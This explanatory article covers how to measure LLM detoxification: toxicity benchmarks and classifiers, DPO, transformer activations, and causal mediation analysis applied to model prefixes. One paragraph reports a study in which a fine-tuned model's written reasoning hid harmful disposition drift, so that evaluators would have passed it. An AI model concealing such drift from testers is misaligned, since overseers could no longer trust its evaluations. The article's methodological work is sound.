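# Separating internal change from prompt-driven effects when judging detoxification training

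## What does detoxification training do, and what is in dispute about it?

Detoxification training is further training that makes a language model produce less toxic text, such as insults, slurs, threats and obscenities. Language models learn from text scraped from the web, which contains many of these, and they can reproduce them even after a harmless prompt. The training does lower toxicity scores. Researchers disagree about what it changes inside the model, and so about how far to trust the lower scores when users' prompts differ from those in the test.

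*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) reports a typical result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. Before and after training, they gave it the same 1,199 prompts, meant to provoke extremely toxic replies, and scored the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.496 before training (the original model) to 0.241 after it (the detoxified model).

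Several things could explain those two numbers. Training may have changed the numerical states the network computes when it processes an insulting prompt. Or it may have left those states alone and changed only the last step, which turns them into a choice of word. Training may also have changed only the *prefix*, the first few tokens of the reply. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and conditions each token on its whole *context*, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has already written, so a civil opening could lead to a civil remainder. In that case, the same model might still continue an abusive opening as abusively as before. The scores might also have fallen a lot on prompts that resemble the training data and only a little on others. Or the classifier's scores may reflect something other than toxicity.

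### How researchers score toxicity

Most toxicity figures, including those for Llama, are based on one set of prompts. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) drew 100,000 sentences from English web text, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and split each sentence in two. The model is given the first half as a prompt and continues it for up to 20 tokens, and a classifier scores the continuation for toxicity.

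Their classifier was Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1, and by convention anything above 0.5 counts as toxic. Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that the text is toxic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a data set that was half toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not correspond to any rate or degree of harm in a real body of text.

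Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a single continuation per prompt is a poor guide to what a model might write. The standard procedure is to sample 25 continuations per prompt and keep the highest toxicity score. The *expected maximum toxicity* is the average of these scores over all prompts. The *toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations counts as toxic.

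Suppose there are two prompts. On prompt A, 24 continuations score 0.10 and one scores 0.90. On prompt B, all 25 score 0.40. The two maxima are 0.90 and 0.40, so the expected maximum toxicity is 0.65 and the toxicity probability is one half. The mean of all 50 scores is about 0.27. If training replaces the one continuation that scored 0.90 with one that scores 0.10, the expected maximum toxicity falls from 0.65 to 0.25, while the mean only falls from 0.27 to 0.25. The expected maximum is deliberately sensitive to single bad outputs because a low mean can hide them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found some highly toxic replies from models whose mean toxicity was only around 0.3.

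The expected maximum also grows with the number of samples. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Gehman and colleagues report 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100 when the model runs without a prompt. The Llama scores come from one continuation per prompt, with the model always choosing its most probable token, so they aren't comparable to an expected maximum.

A toxicity score can fall even when the model and its text stay the same, because Jigsaw retrained its Perspective classifier from time to time, often without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old text with a newer version. The number of toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method only months old, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Comparisons are sound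 only if the same version of the classifier scores both models. Soon nobody will be able to rerun old comparisons, because the service will end on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Yang and colleagues instead used Detoxify, an open classifier that anyone can download and keep fixed. This solves the problem of versions, but Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's public data sets and, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, so a model that merely stopped swearing would look detoxified. *DSCD*, a 2025 paper on a detoxification method, gives some evidence that this happens. It reports less success when GPT-4o judges the outputs than when a smaller classifier does, and attributes the difference to the smaller classifier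 matching words from its training data without regard to meaning.

Stock phrases can also lower a toxicity score. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues found an average expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts of 0.62 for models that had only been pre-trained and 0.33 for instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned models often wrote phrases like "as a helpful assistant". Without these phrases, their scores rose slightly but stayed well below those of the pre-trained models, so the phrases explain only a little of the gap in this case.

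### Three ways to train a model out of toxicity

The simplest method is to continue pretraining the model on cleaner text. Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2 on non-toxic web documents, and its expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.57. Training on toxic documents instead raised it to 0.85. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a more recent variant, which first rewrites toxic text to make it less toxic while keeping its meaning, then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten version.

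Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes more steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on good examples. Then people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to assign a higher number to the reply they preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty, scaled by a coefficient $\beta$, for drifting from its starting point.

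Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any given reward, the penalised problem has an exact solution: the best model takes the starting model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Turned around, this expresses the reward of a reply through the ratio between the new model's probability and the old one's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two replies to the same prompt. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training makes small:

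$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\rho(y_l)}{\rho(y_w)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In this formula, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred reply (in detoxification, the non-toxic one) and $y_l$ is the dispreferred reply. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of these triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed a reply's probability, and $\beta$ is the drift coefficient introduced earlier. Rafailov and colleagues write the same quantity using the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, as the average of $-\log\sigma(z)$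 with $z=\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)$.

At the start of training the two models are identical, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the non-toxic reply and halving that of the toxic one reduces the loss to 0.626. But cutting the non-toxic reply to nine tenths of its original probability and the toxic one to a tenth gives an even lower loss, 0.589, because the loss depends only on how large the first ratio is relative to the second. The loss doesn't specify what the model will write in place of the toxic reply, and it contains no term for the network's internal states. Any internal change that raises the first ratio relative to the second will lower the loss, which is one reason why the effects of a successful DPO run are disputed.

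### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its context into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer reads each vector and adds to it, and the running total is called the *residual stream*.

Two kinds of component do the adding. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier positions in the context. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of *neurons*. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that reaches it, the MLP adds

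$$\sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. Each neuron $i$ has a vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ that determines which inputs excite it and a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ that it writes into the stream, in proportion to $m_i$. Llama and other recent models compute $m_i$ in a slightly more complicated way, but the sum has the same form.

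The vectors $\mathbf{k}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are *weights*, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The numbers $m_i$ and the contents of the residual stream are *activations*, which the network computes separately for each context. Its activations for a context are its *internal representation* of that context. After the last layer, the network compares the final vector with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The closer the match, the more likely that token is to come next.

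### Three claims that a lower score runs together

People who call a model "detoxified" often don't distinguish between the claims that its weights changed, that its representations changed, and that its better behaviour will hold in other settings. A lower toxicity score on the same prompts supports these claims to very different degrees.

A difference in toxicity scores before and after training shows that the weights changed, provided the prompts, sampling procedure and classifier are the same and the difference is too large to be chance. This follows because a network with fixed weights assigns the same probabilities to the same prompt every time. However, whoever ran the training already knew that the weights had changed.

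A fall in toxicity does not prove that the model's representations changed. In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) left every layer of a small GPT-2 unchanged and altered only the output vectors, using a linear transformation learned from toxic and non-toxic comments. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.296. Given the same context, the altered network computes exactly the same activations as the original, and only the final step of matching them to the output vectors differs. If activations are recorded while each model writes its own reply, however, they will differ because the replies, and therefore the contexts, diverge after a few tokens. A fair comparison feeds both models identical text.

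Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights in a model's layers, so some activations nearly always shift. The useful question is how much of the fall in toxicity comes from those shifts. Mediation analysis, a family of statistical methods for dividing an effect among its causal pathways, is one way to estimate this.

The claim about behaviour elsewhere needs a definition before anyone can test it. Philosophers call properties of this kind dispositions. On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M were C to occur. A standard objection is that a fragile glass in packing material would not break if struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. Some philosophers reply that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck *without* its packing, and that stating the conditions in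 full removes the puzzle.

That advice also applies to language models. Here, a model's *disposition* means what it would do across a stated range of prompts, contexts and later changes to the model, including ones nobody has tested. Its *surface response* is its output on the prompts and contexts that someone has tested. Both differ from a capability; *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. For example, a detoxified model may well still be able to quote a slur for a content moderator.

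A changed disposition and a changed surface response predict the same low toxicity score on the original test prompts, but different scores on new cases. Suppose the stated range covers paraphrases of the prompts, replies that begin with a ten-token toxic prefix, and brief further training on harmless text. If the disposition changed over that range, the detoxified model should score clearly below the original model in each of these conditions. If only the surface response changed, the gap between the models should close as the conditions become less like the original test. The comparison has to use the same condition for both models, because a toxic prefix will probably raise both scores. If the gap remained under paraphrase but disappeared after a toxic prefix, that would mean the disposition had changed over a narrower range than the one first stated.

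Training that makes a model more harmful can change its activations without visibly changing its answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice with a rising share of subtly harmful examples. Readings of its activations moved steadily as the share rose, but with up to three-quarters of the examples harmful, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With the written reasoning switched off, the same model's answers worsened steadily as the share rose. Kaplan concludes that the disposition had drifted all along and that the reasoning hid it. One could equally say that the model has one disposition when it reasons and another when it does not. Both descriptions predict the same answers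 as long as the tester reports whether reasoning was on, which matters because a tester who had tried only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have passed the model.

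## How do epidemiologists split an effect into direct and indirect parts?

In its simplest form, mediation analysis separates a treatment's indirect effect, which passes through one intermediate variable called the *mediator*, from its direct effect, which does not. For example, doctors suspected that birth-control pills cause thrombosis, but the pills also lower the risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how many of the women taking it would otherwise have become pregnant. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, argues that the direct effect is more useful to science because it does not vary with marital status and applies across societies. A fall in toxicity scores may likewise combine effects from pathways that behave differently on new prompts.

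### Why adjusting for the mediator can mislead

The traditional method uses two regressions, as Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart explain in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2020). One predicts the mediator from the treatment, and the other predicts the outcome from both the treatment and the mediator. The treatment's coefficient in the outcome regression counts as the direct effect. The indirect effect is the treatment's coefficient in the mediator regression multiplied by the mediator's coefficient in the outcome regression.

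This product generally matches a causal effect only under strong conditions, even when both regressions are linear. For example, the mediator must affect the outcome equally in treated and untreated people, and the regressions must account for every common cause of the variables. The method remains popular. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed mediation studies published in leading psychology and psychiatry journals between 2013 and 2018 and found that fewer than 4% used the newer causal methods.

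Those newer methods go back to *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992), which showed that adjusting for the mediator can give a biased estimate of the direct effect. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, and some patients take aspirin for them. Suppose severely ill patients also take aspirin, with or without the drug. Among aspirin takers, the untreated patients are then mostly severely ill, while the treated ones include many who took it only for a headache. Comparing the two groups would favour the drug even if it did nothing for the disease.

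### The definitions

The causal approach defines the effects before choosing any regression. Let $A$ be the treatment (1 for treated, 0 for untreated), $M$ the mediator and $Y$ the outcome. $Y(a)$ is the *potential outcome*, the outcome a patient would have if the treatment were set to $a$, and $M(a)$ is the value the mediator would then take. $Y(a,m)$ is the outcome if someone set the treatment to $a$ and the mediator to $m$. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over patients, the *total effect* is

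$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1,M(1))-Y(0,M(0))].$$

The two forms are equal because a patient who receives treatment $a$ and is otherwise left alone has the mediator value $M(a)$.

The *controlled direct effect* compares treatment with no treatment while holding everyone's mediator at the same chosen value $m$:

$$\text{CDE}(m)=\mathbb{E}[Y(1,m)-Y(0,m)].$$

This direct effect can differ for each value of $m$. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated with a drug, and the drug helps this patient only when aspirin is present. The drug therefore has no effect on the patient when aspirin is fixed at zero, but it does when aspirin is fixed at an effective dose. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin alongside the drug needs to know both effects.

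The drug's manufacturer may have another question in mind: would the drug still work if a new formulation no longer caused headaches? Patients would then go on taking whatever aspirin they take for other reasons, and the amount would vary from person to person. The relevant quantity leaves each patient's mediator at its own untreated value, $M(0)$:

$$\text{PDE}=\mathbb{E}[Y(1,M(0))-Y(0,M(0))].$$

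Robins and Greenland called this the *pure direct effect*. Pearl kept the definition but renamed the effect the *natural direct effect*, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). This effect is zero for the patient who takes aspirin only if treated.

A controlled indirect effect does not exist, because no value of the mediator switches off the direct path. One can, however, leave the patient untreated and give the mediator the value that treatment would have produced. This gives the *pure indirect effect*:

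$$\text{PIE}=\mathbb{E}[Y(0,M(1))-Y(0,M(0))].$$

The pure effects need not add up to the total, since treatment and mediator may do something together that neither does alone. The *interaction* is the amount by which the treatment's effect changes when the mediator moves from $M(0)$ to $M(1)$:

$$\text{INT}=\mathbb{E}\big[\{Y(1,M(1))-Y(0,M(1))\}-\{Y(1,M(0))-Y(0,M(0))\}\big].$$

Adding the three quantities and writing $Y_{ab}$ for $Y(a,M(b))$ gives

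$$\begin{aligned}\text{PDE}+\text{PIE}+\text{INT}&=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_{10}-Y_{00})+(Y_{01}-Y_{00})+(Y_{11}-Y_{01}-Y_{10}+Y_{00})\big]\\&=\mathbb{E}[Y_{11}-Y_{00}]=\text{TE}.\end{aligned}$$

The $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$ terms cancel, as do all but one of the $Y_{00}$ terms. The identity holds without assumptions about linearity or the form of the interaction.

Suppose a drug gives the following recovery rates:

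| | Mediator at its untreated value, $M(0)$ | Mediator at its treated value, $M(1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 40% | 45% |
| Treated | 50% | 70% |

The pure direct effect is 10 percentage points, the pure indirect effect is 5 and the interaction is 15, which together make the total effect of 30. Mittinty and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models*, express the same four averages as a regression:

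$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a,M(a^*))]=\beta_0+\beta_1a+\beta_2a^*+\beta_3aa^*.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is 40, and $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the interaction.

Interaction can even be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero even though taking the drug helps.

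Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, divided the total effect into four parts rather than three. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes this version, which keeps the pure indirect effect and the interaction, now called the *mediated interaction*. It splits the pure direct effect into a controlled direct effect, with the mediator held at a reference level $m^*$, and a *reference interaction*, which is the remainder. The analyst chooses $m^*$, and the choice can matter a lot. For Pearl's aspirin patient, with recovery counted as 1, the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction are both 0 if the reference level is no aspirin, but 1 and −1 respectively if it is an effective dose. The four-way version is therefore most informative when the mediator has an obvious reference level. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated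 interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) complain that statisticians often treat the mediated interaction as a nuisance, although it can be clinically informative.

### One name for two indirect effects

Authors use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Pearl holds the treatment at the untreated level, which gives the pure indirect effect, 5 points in the table above. *Causal mediation analysis with mediator values below an assay limit* (Chernofsky, Bosch and Lok, 2021) holds it at the treated level and computes $\mathbb{E}[Y(1,M(1))-Y(1,M(0))]$, which is 20 points. Both define the natural direct effect the same way, and it is 10 points. The mediator therefore carries a sixth of the total effect under Pearl's definition and two-thirds under the other, so a reader who didn't check the formula could misread the result.

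The gap between 5 and 20 is the interaction. The definition at the treated level includes it in the indirect effect, so the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. Pearl's two effects add up to the total only if the interaction is zero, as in linear models without a product term. Pearl proves that, in general, the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change, from treated to untreated. In the table, the reverse indirect effect is 50 − 70 = −20, so the total is 10 − (−20) = 30.

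Mittinty and Vansteelandt present both conventions and note that the decomposition is not unique. Either convention is acceptable, but the data don't determine whether a joint effect should count as direct or indirect. Reporting the interaction separately avoids the choice.

### A patient both treated and untreated

The pure direct effect contains the quantity $Y(1,M(0))$, a *nested counterfactual*. It is the outcome a patient would have if they took the drug but kept the aspirin intake they would have had without it. Doctors can't observe this outcome because they see each patient's aspirin intake either with the drug or without it, but not both. Chernofsky and colleagues call the quantity a "cross-worlds" term for this reason.

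Robins and Greenland showed that a crossover trial, which treats the same people at one time and not at another, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. (A language model, unlike a patient, can be rerun from exactly the same starting point.) When the exposure and mediator interact, a trial that randomises both the exposure and a way of blocking the mediator's effect is not enough to separate the two effects either, but it can estimate how much of the disease caused by the exposure could be prevented by controlling the mediator.

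Suppose that a drug and aspirin together would cure half of all patients, that neither works alone, and that half of all patients would take aspirin if they were not given the drug. If these aspirin takers are exactly the patients whom the combination would cure, the average of $Y(1,M(0))$ is 50%. If they are exactly the other half, it is 0%. If taking aspirin is unrelated to responding to the combination, it is 25%. A trial that randomised both the drug and aspirin would give the same results in all three cases, because it would measure how many patients respond to the combination but not whether those patients would have taken aspirin without the drug.

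Medical researchers therefore have to assume something about how the traits are related. In the version that Mittinty and Vansteelandt give, with $L$ for characteristics measured before treatment and $\perp$ for "is independent of", the assumptions are:

- **No unmeasured confounding of treatment and outcome:** $Y(a,m)\perp A\mid L$. Among patients with the same $L$, those who get the treatment would not have done better or worse anyway.
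- **No unmeasured confounding of treatment and mediator:** $M(a)\perp A\mid L$.
- **No unmeasured confounding of mediator and outcome:** $Y(a,m)\perp M\mid A=a,L$. Among similar patients on the same treatment, the mediator varies as if by chance.
- **Cross-world independence:** $Y(a,m)\perp M(a^*)\mid L$. How a patient would respond under one treatment tells nothing about the mediator value that the same patient would have under the other.

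Randomising the treatment secures the two assumptions about how patients come to receive it. It does not secure the other two, since patients still "choose" their own mediator values. The data must also contain enough variety: any mediator value that occurs among untreated patients has to be possible among similar treated ones. Under these conditions one can replace the impossible patient by a combination of real ones:

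$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1,M(0))]=\sum_{l}\sum_{m}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=1,M=m,L=l]\;P(M=m\mid A=0,L=l)\;P(L=l).$$

This is the *mediation formula*. It averages the outcomes of treated patients at each mediator value, weighting each value by how common it is among similar untreated patients. In the aspirin example it gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 0% = 25%, which is correct if the traits are unrelated and wrong in the other two cases.

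Cross-world independence attracts the most criticism. Naimi and colleagues (2014) list it among the reasons why natural effects are hard to interpret. Jiang, Hughes and Hejazi (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Indirect Effects When Mediators Are Left-Censored by Assay Limit*, point out that no experimental design can enforce it, even with randomisation. Pearl derives it from the more general assumption that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus some noise, and that the noise terms are independent of one another. That makes it look less arbitrary, but the independence of the noise is just as hard to test, and the critics seem right that a researcher has to take it on trust. Jiang and colleagues still use natural effects because they are so common. In their Covid-19 application they also use a newer framework, which instead assumes that one could, in principle, separate the treatment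 into components acting on different pathways, an assumption that an experiment could test.

### When treatment affects a confounder

Another difficulty arises when the treatment changes something that influences both the mediator and the outcome. For example, a medication for opioid addiction may affect withdrawal symptoms, which may increase both craving and drug use. If craving is the mediator, ignoring withdrawal leaves the relation between craving and drug use confounded. Adjusting for withdrawal as if it were a baseline characteristic is also wrong, as *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* explains for a similar case, because withdrawal is a result of the treatment. The adjustment would remove any effect the medication has through withdrawal.

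The nested counterfactual $Y(1,M(0))$ is also a problem here because it requires withdrawal to take its treated value where it influences drug use directly and its untreated value where it influences craving. Theorists call such a variable a *recanting witness*. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that in most settings natural effects cannot be recovered from data when a recanting witness is present, so measuring withdrawal perfectly or recruiting more patients would not help.

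One solution is to define direct and indirect effects differently. Mittinty and Vansteelandt count only the path from treatment straight to mediator to outcome as indirect. They include in the direct effect every path that starts by changing the confounder, even if it later passes through the mediator. The two effects still add up to the total effect, but the direct effect now includes some influence that goes through craving, which readers may not expect.

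*Interventional effects* change the question instead. They give each patient a mediator value drawn at random from those of a whole group, rather than the patient's own value under the other treatment. If $G(a)$ is a random draw from the distribution of $M(a)$, usually among patients with the same baseline characteristics, the effects are

$$\text{IDE}=\mathbb{E}[Y(1,G(0))-Y(0,G(0))],\qquad \text{IIE}=\mathbb{E}[Y(1,G(1))-Y(1,G(0))].$$

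*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* describes the difference as setting individual values versus shifting a distribution. In the aspirin example, the average of $Y(1,G(0))$ is 25% no matter which patients would take aspirin without the treatment, because aspirin use is drawn at random, independently of how each patient would respond. Researchers no longer need to assume cross-world independence, and the treatment may affect confounders of the mediator and outcome, as long as researchers measure those confounders. They still need to rule out unmeasured confounding.

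Díaz, Williams and Rudolph (2022), in *Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders*, acknowledge two drawbacks of interventional effects. First, the two effects add up to $\mathbb{E}[Y(1,G(1))-Y(0,G(0))]$, which is not the average treatment effect, because patients do not normally get their mediator values at random. Second, the indirect effect can be non-zero even if the treatment affects no individual through the mediator. Suppose the drug makes half of patients take aspirin, which does nothing for them, while the other half would recover with aspirin but never take it. Nobody benefits through aspirin. But if one redistributes the aspirin at random, half of those who could benefit receive it, and a quarter of all patients recover. Interventional effects can therefore be badly misleading about how a treatment works in individuals. They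 are better suited to predicting what would happen if one shifted the mediator across a population.

### Naltrexone, buprenorphine and craving

Díaz and colleagues applied interventional effects to a trial of two medications for opioid use disorder. Extended-release naltrexone blocks the effects of opioids, while buprenorphine-naloxone contains an opioid that partly replaces the illicit one. Earlier studies had found that patients on naltrexone used opioids less, but it was unclear why. Díaz and colleagues asked how much of the difference came from naltrexone reducing craving.

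The treatment variable was 1 for naltrexone and 0 for buprenorphine-naloxone, so "untreated" here means given buprenorphine-naloxone. Patients reported their craving weekly, and the outcome was illicit opioid use in week 4, detected through urine tests or interviews. Depressive and withdrawal symptoms may respond to the medication and affect both craving and drug use, so the analysis could not use natural effects. It treated these symptoms as confounders that change over time.

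The estimated direct effect was a reduction of 8.8 percentage points in the risk of illicit use (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 12.9). This compares patients on naltrexone with patients on buprenorphine-naloxone if both groups had the craving levels typical of buprenorphine-naloxone. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the true effect could be little more than half the estimate. "Direct" means only that the effect does not pass through reported craving. It could pass through withdrawal or depression, or come from naltrexone blocking opioids.

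The estimated indirect effect was a reduction of 0.4 points. This is the change expected if everyone stayed on naltrexone while craving shifted from the levels typical of buprenorphine-naloxone to those typical of naltrexone. The interval runs from a reduction of 1.9 points to an increase of 1.1, so the data do not show whether this pathway helps, harms or does nothing. A large benefit through craving is unlikely, though, because even 1.9 points is less than half of 4.8, the smallest reduction in the direct effect's interval. Díaz and colleagues conclude that the advantage of naltrexone is not due to craving, but it would be safer to conclude that it is mostly not due to craving. The small estimate could mean that the two medications produced similar craving or that craving made little difference to drug use.

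The intervals reflect sampling error but not the considerable chance that an assumption is false. The trial assigned medications at random, but the analysis covers only patients who started treatment. Starting naltrexone was harder because patients first had to clear all opioids from their bodies. Those who managed it may have been more motivated or less dependent than those who started buprenorphine-naloxone, which would make naltrexone look better and inflate the direct effect. Díaz and colleagues adjusted for more than 30 baseline characteristics to reduce this bias, but no one can be sure that these were enough. Their estimates also describe what would have happened if nobody had dropped out, with missing drug tests counted as positive.

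The method also requires a mediator with only a few possible values. Díaz and colleagues know of no way to estimate the necessary distribution for a continuous or high-dimensional mediator without assuming the distribution's form. A craving score meets this requirement, but a language model's activations do not, because they consist of thousands of continuous values at each token.

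## How can the same split be applied to a detoxified model?

For detoxification, the treatment $A$ is the model's weights, with 0 for the original model and 1 for the detoxified one. The outcome $Y$ is the toxicity of the text the model writes, and the candidate mediator $C$ is the model's context. A mediator must be something the treatment changes, and training cannot change a prompt that a tester wrote beforehand. So when both models receive the same fixed prompts, those prompts mediate none of the fall in toxicity.

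A fixed prompt $x$ is the same under both treatments, so the pure indirect effect is the average of $Y(0,x)-Y(0,x)$, which is zero. The interaction is zero for the same reason, so the direct effect equals the total effect. This holds even if the prompts are extremely toxic and the result depends heavily on them.

Training can act through the context only if it changes the text in the context. The most obvious example is the model's own prefix. A model that reasons in writing before it answers also conditions the answer on that reasoning, and a model in a conversation conditions each reply on its own earlier turns. Users may also type different things to a model that has stopped swearing. Each of these can be a mediator and needs its own experiment.

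A developer may release the detoxified model with new standing instructions, which precede every conversation. The new instructions are a second treatment, not a mediator, because training did not cause the change in instructions. Giving both models the same instructions removes this second treatment from the comparison.

### Mediators and effect modifiers

Someone who calls an improvement "prompt-driven" may mean only that it is large on some prompts and small on others. In that case the prompt is an *effect modifier*, meaning that the size of training's effect depends on the prompt, but training does not change the prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found alcohol raised the risk of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and lowered it in older ones. Age modifies the effect of drinking, but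 none of the effect passes through age, because drinking does not change anyone's age.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training lowers average toxicity from 0.60 to 0.25 on insulting prompts and from 0.10 to 0.08 on polite ones. A test with equal numbers of each would show an average fall of 0.185. If only one prompt in ten were insulting, the fall would be 0.053. Both tests compare the same models, and none of the effect passes through the prompt in either test.

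The same opening words can be an effect modifier or a mediator, depending on who writes them. If a tester writes a ten-token insult and makes both models continue from it, the insult is an effect modifier, and the difference in toxicity between the models is the controlled direct effect at that prefix. If each model writes its own first ten tokens, the prefix is a mediator. Starting both models from a toxic prefix is a useful test, but it does not measure how often training produces a civil opening, so it cannot show how much of the fall in toxicity in ordinary use comes from civil openings.

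### The four runs

To measure that, the tester makes each model continue from its own prefix and from the other model's:

1. Choose a prefix length $k$, say five tokens. Give both models the same prompt and sample the first $k$ tokens of a reply from each. Call the original model's prefix $C_0$ and the detoxified model's prefix $C_1$.
2. Give each model the prompt followed by $C_0$, and separately the prompt followed by $C_1$. Each time, let it write a fixed number of further tokens.
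3. Score only those further tokens, using the same version of the same classifier for all four runs.
4. Repeat with many sampled prefixes for each prompt. Average the scores within each prompt, then over prompts.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with other values of $k$.

A model behaves as it normally would when it continues its own prefix. These runs give $Y(0,C_0)$ for the original model and $Y(1,C_1)$ for the detoxified model, and their difference is the total effect on the text after the prefix. In the crossed runs, $Y(1,C_0)$ is the toxicity when the detoxified model continues the original model's prefix, and $Y(0,C_1)$ is the toxicity when the original model continues the detoxified model's prefix.

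Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, write the probability of a reply as the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. A crossed run takes the openings from one model and the rest from the other. For a prompt $x$, the average toxicity when model $a$ continues from model $b$'s prefixes is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a,C_b)\mid x]=\sum_c \pi_b(c\mid x)\,T_a(x,c),$$

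where $\pi_b(c\mid x)$ is the probability that model $b$ opens its reply with the tokens $c$, and $T_a(x,c)$ is the average toxicity of what model $a$ writes after them. This has the same form as the mediation formula in epidemiology, but the tester can sample from both models directly and does not have to estimate anything from different groups of patients.

Doctors cannot observe the corresponding quantity for a patient, but a researcher can produce a language model's output under any intervention, as *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out. The troublesome assumption of cross-world independence also holds by construction because, for a given prompt, the random draws that select the prefix are separate from those that select the rest, and the second model receives only the first model's words. Natural and interventional effects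 are therefore the same here, and the parts add up to the total effect.

The detoxified model must receive the prefix as tokens and compute its own activations for them. Text-generation software usually stores the activations of earlier tokens to save time. If the tester passed these stored activations along with the prefix, the detoxified model would work partly from the original model's internal processing, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the text.

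#### Scoring, sampling and prefix length

The score leaves out the prefix because the other model may have written it. If the original model opens with a slur and the detoxified model continues with an apology, a score for the whole reply would count the slur against the detoxified model. However, scoring only the remainder can miss toxicity that depends on the prefix. For example, the words "and so are all his friends" look harmless alone but not after "He is an idiot". As a check, a human or a second model could read the whole reply and rate only the remainder.

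The tester also needs a rule for replies that end within the first $k$ tokens, since a detoxified model may stop after a short refusal. Dropping those replies would remove some of the clearest successes of training. Scoring them zero would treat the absence of text as non-toxic text, which is reasonable for some purposes. Either rule is defensible if the tester chooses it in advance and reports how many replies it affects.

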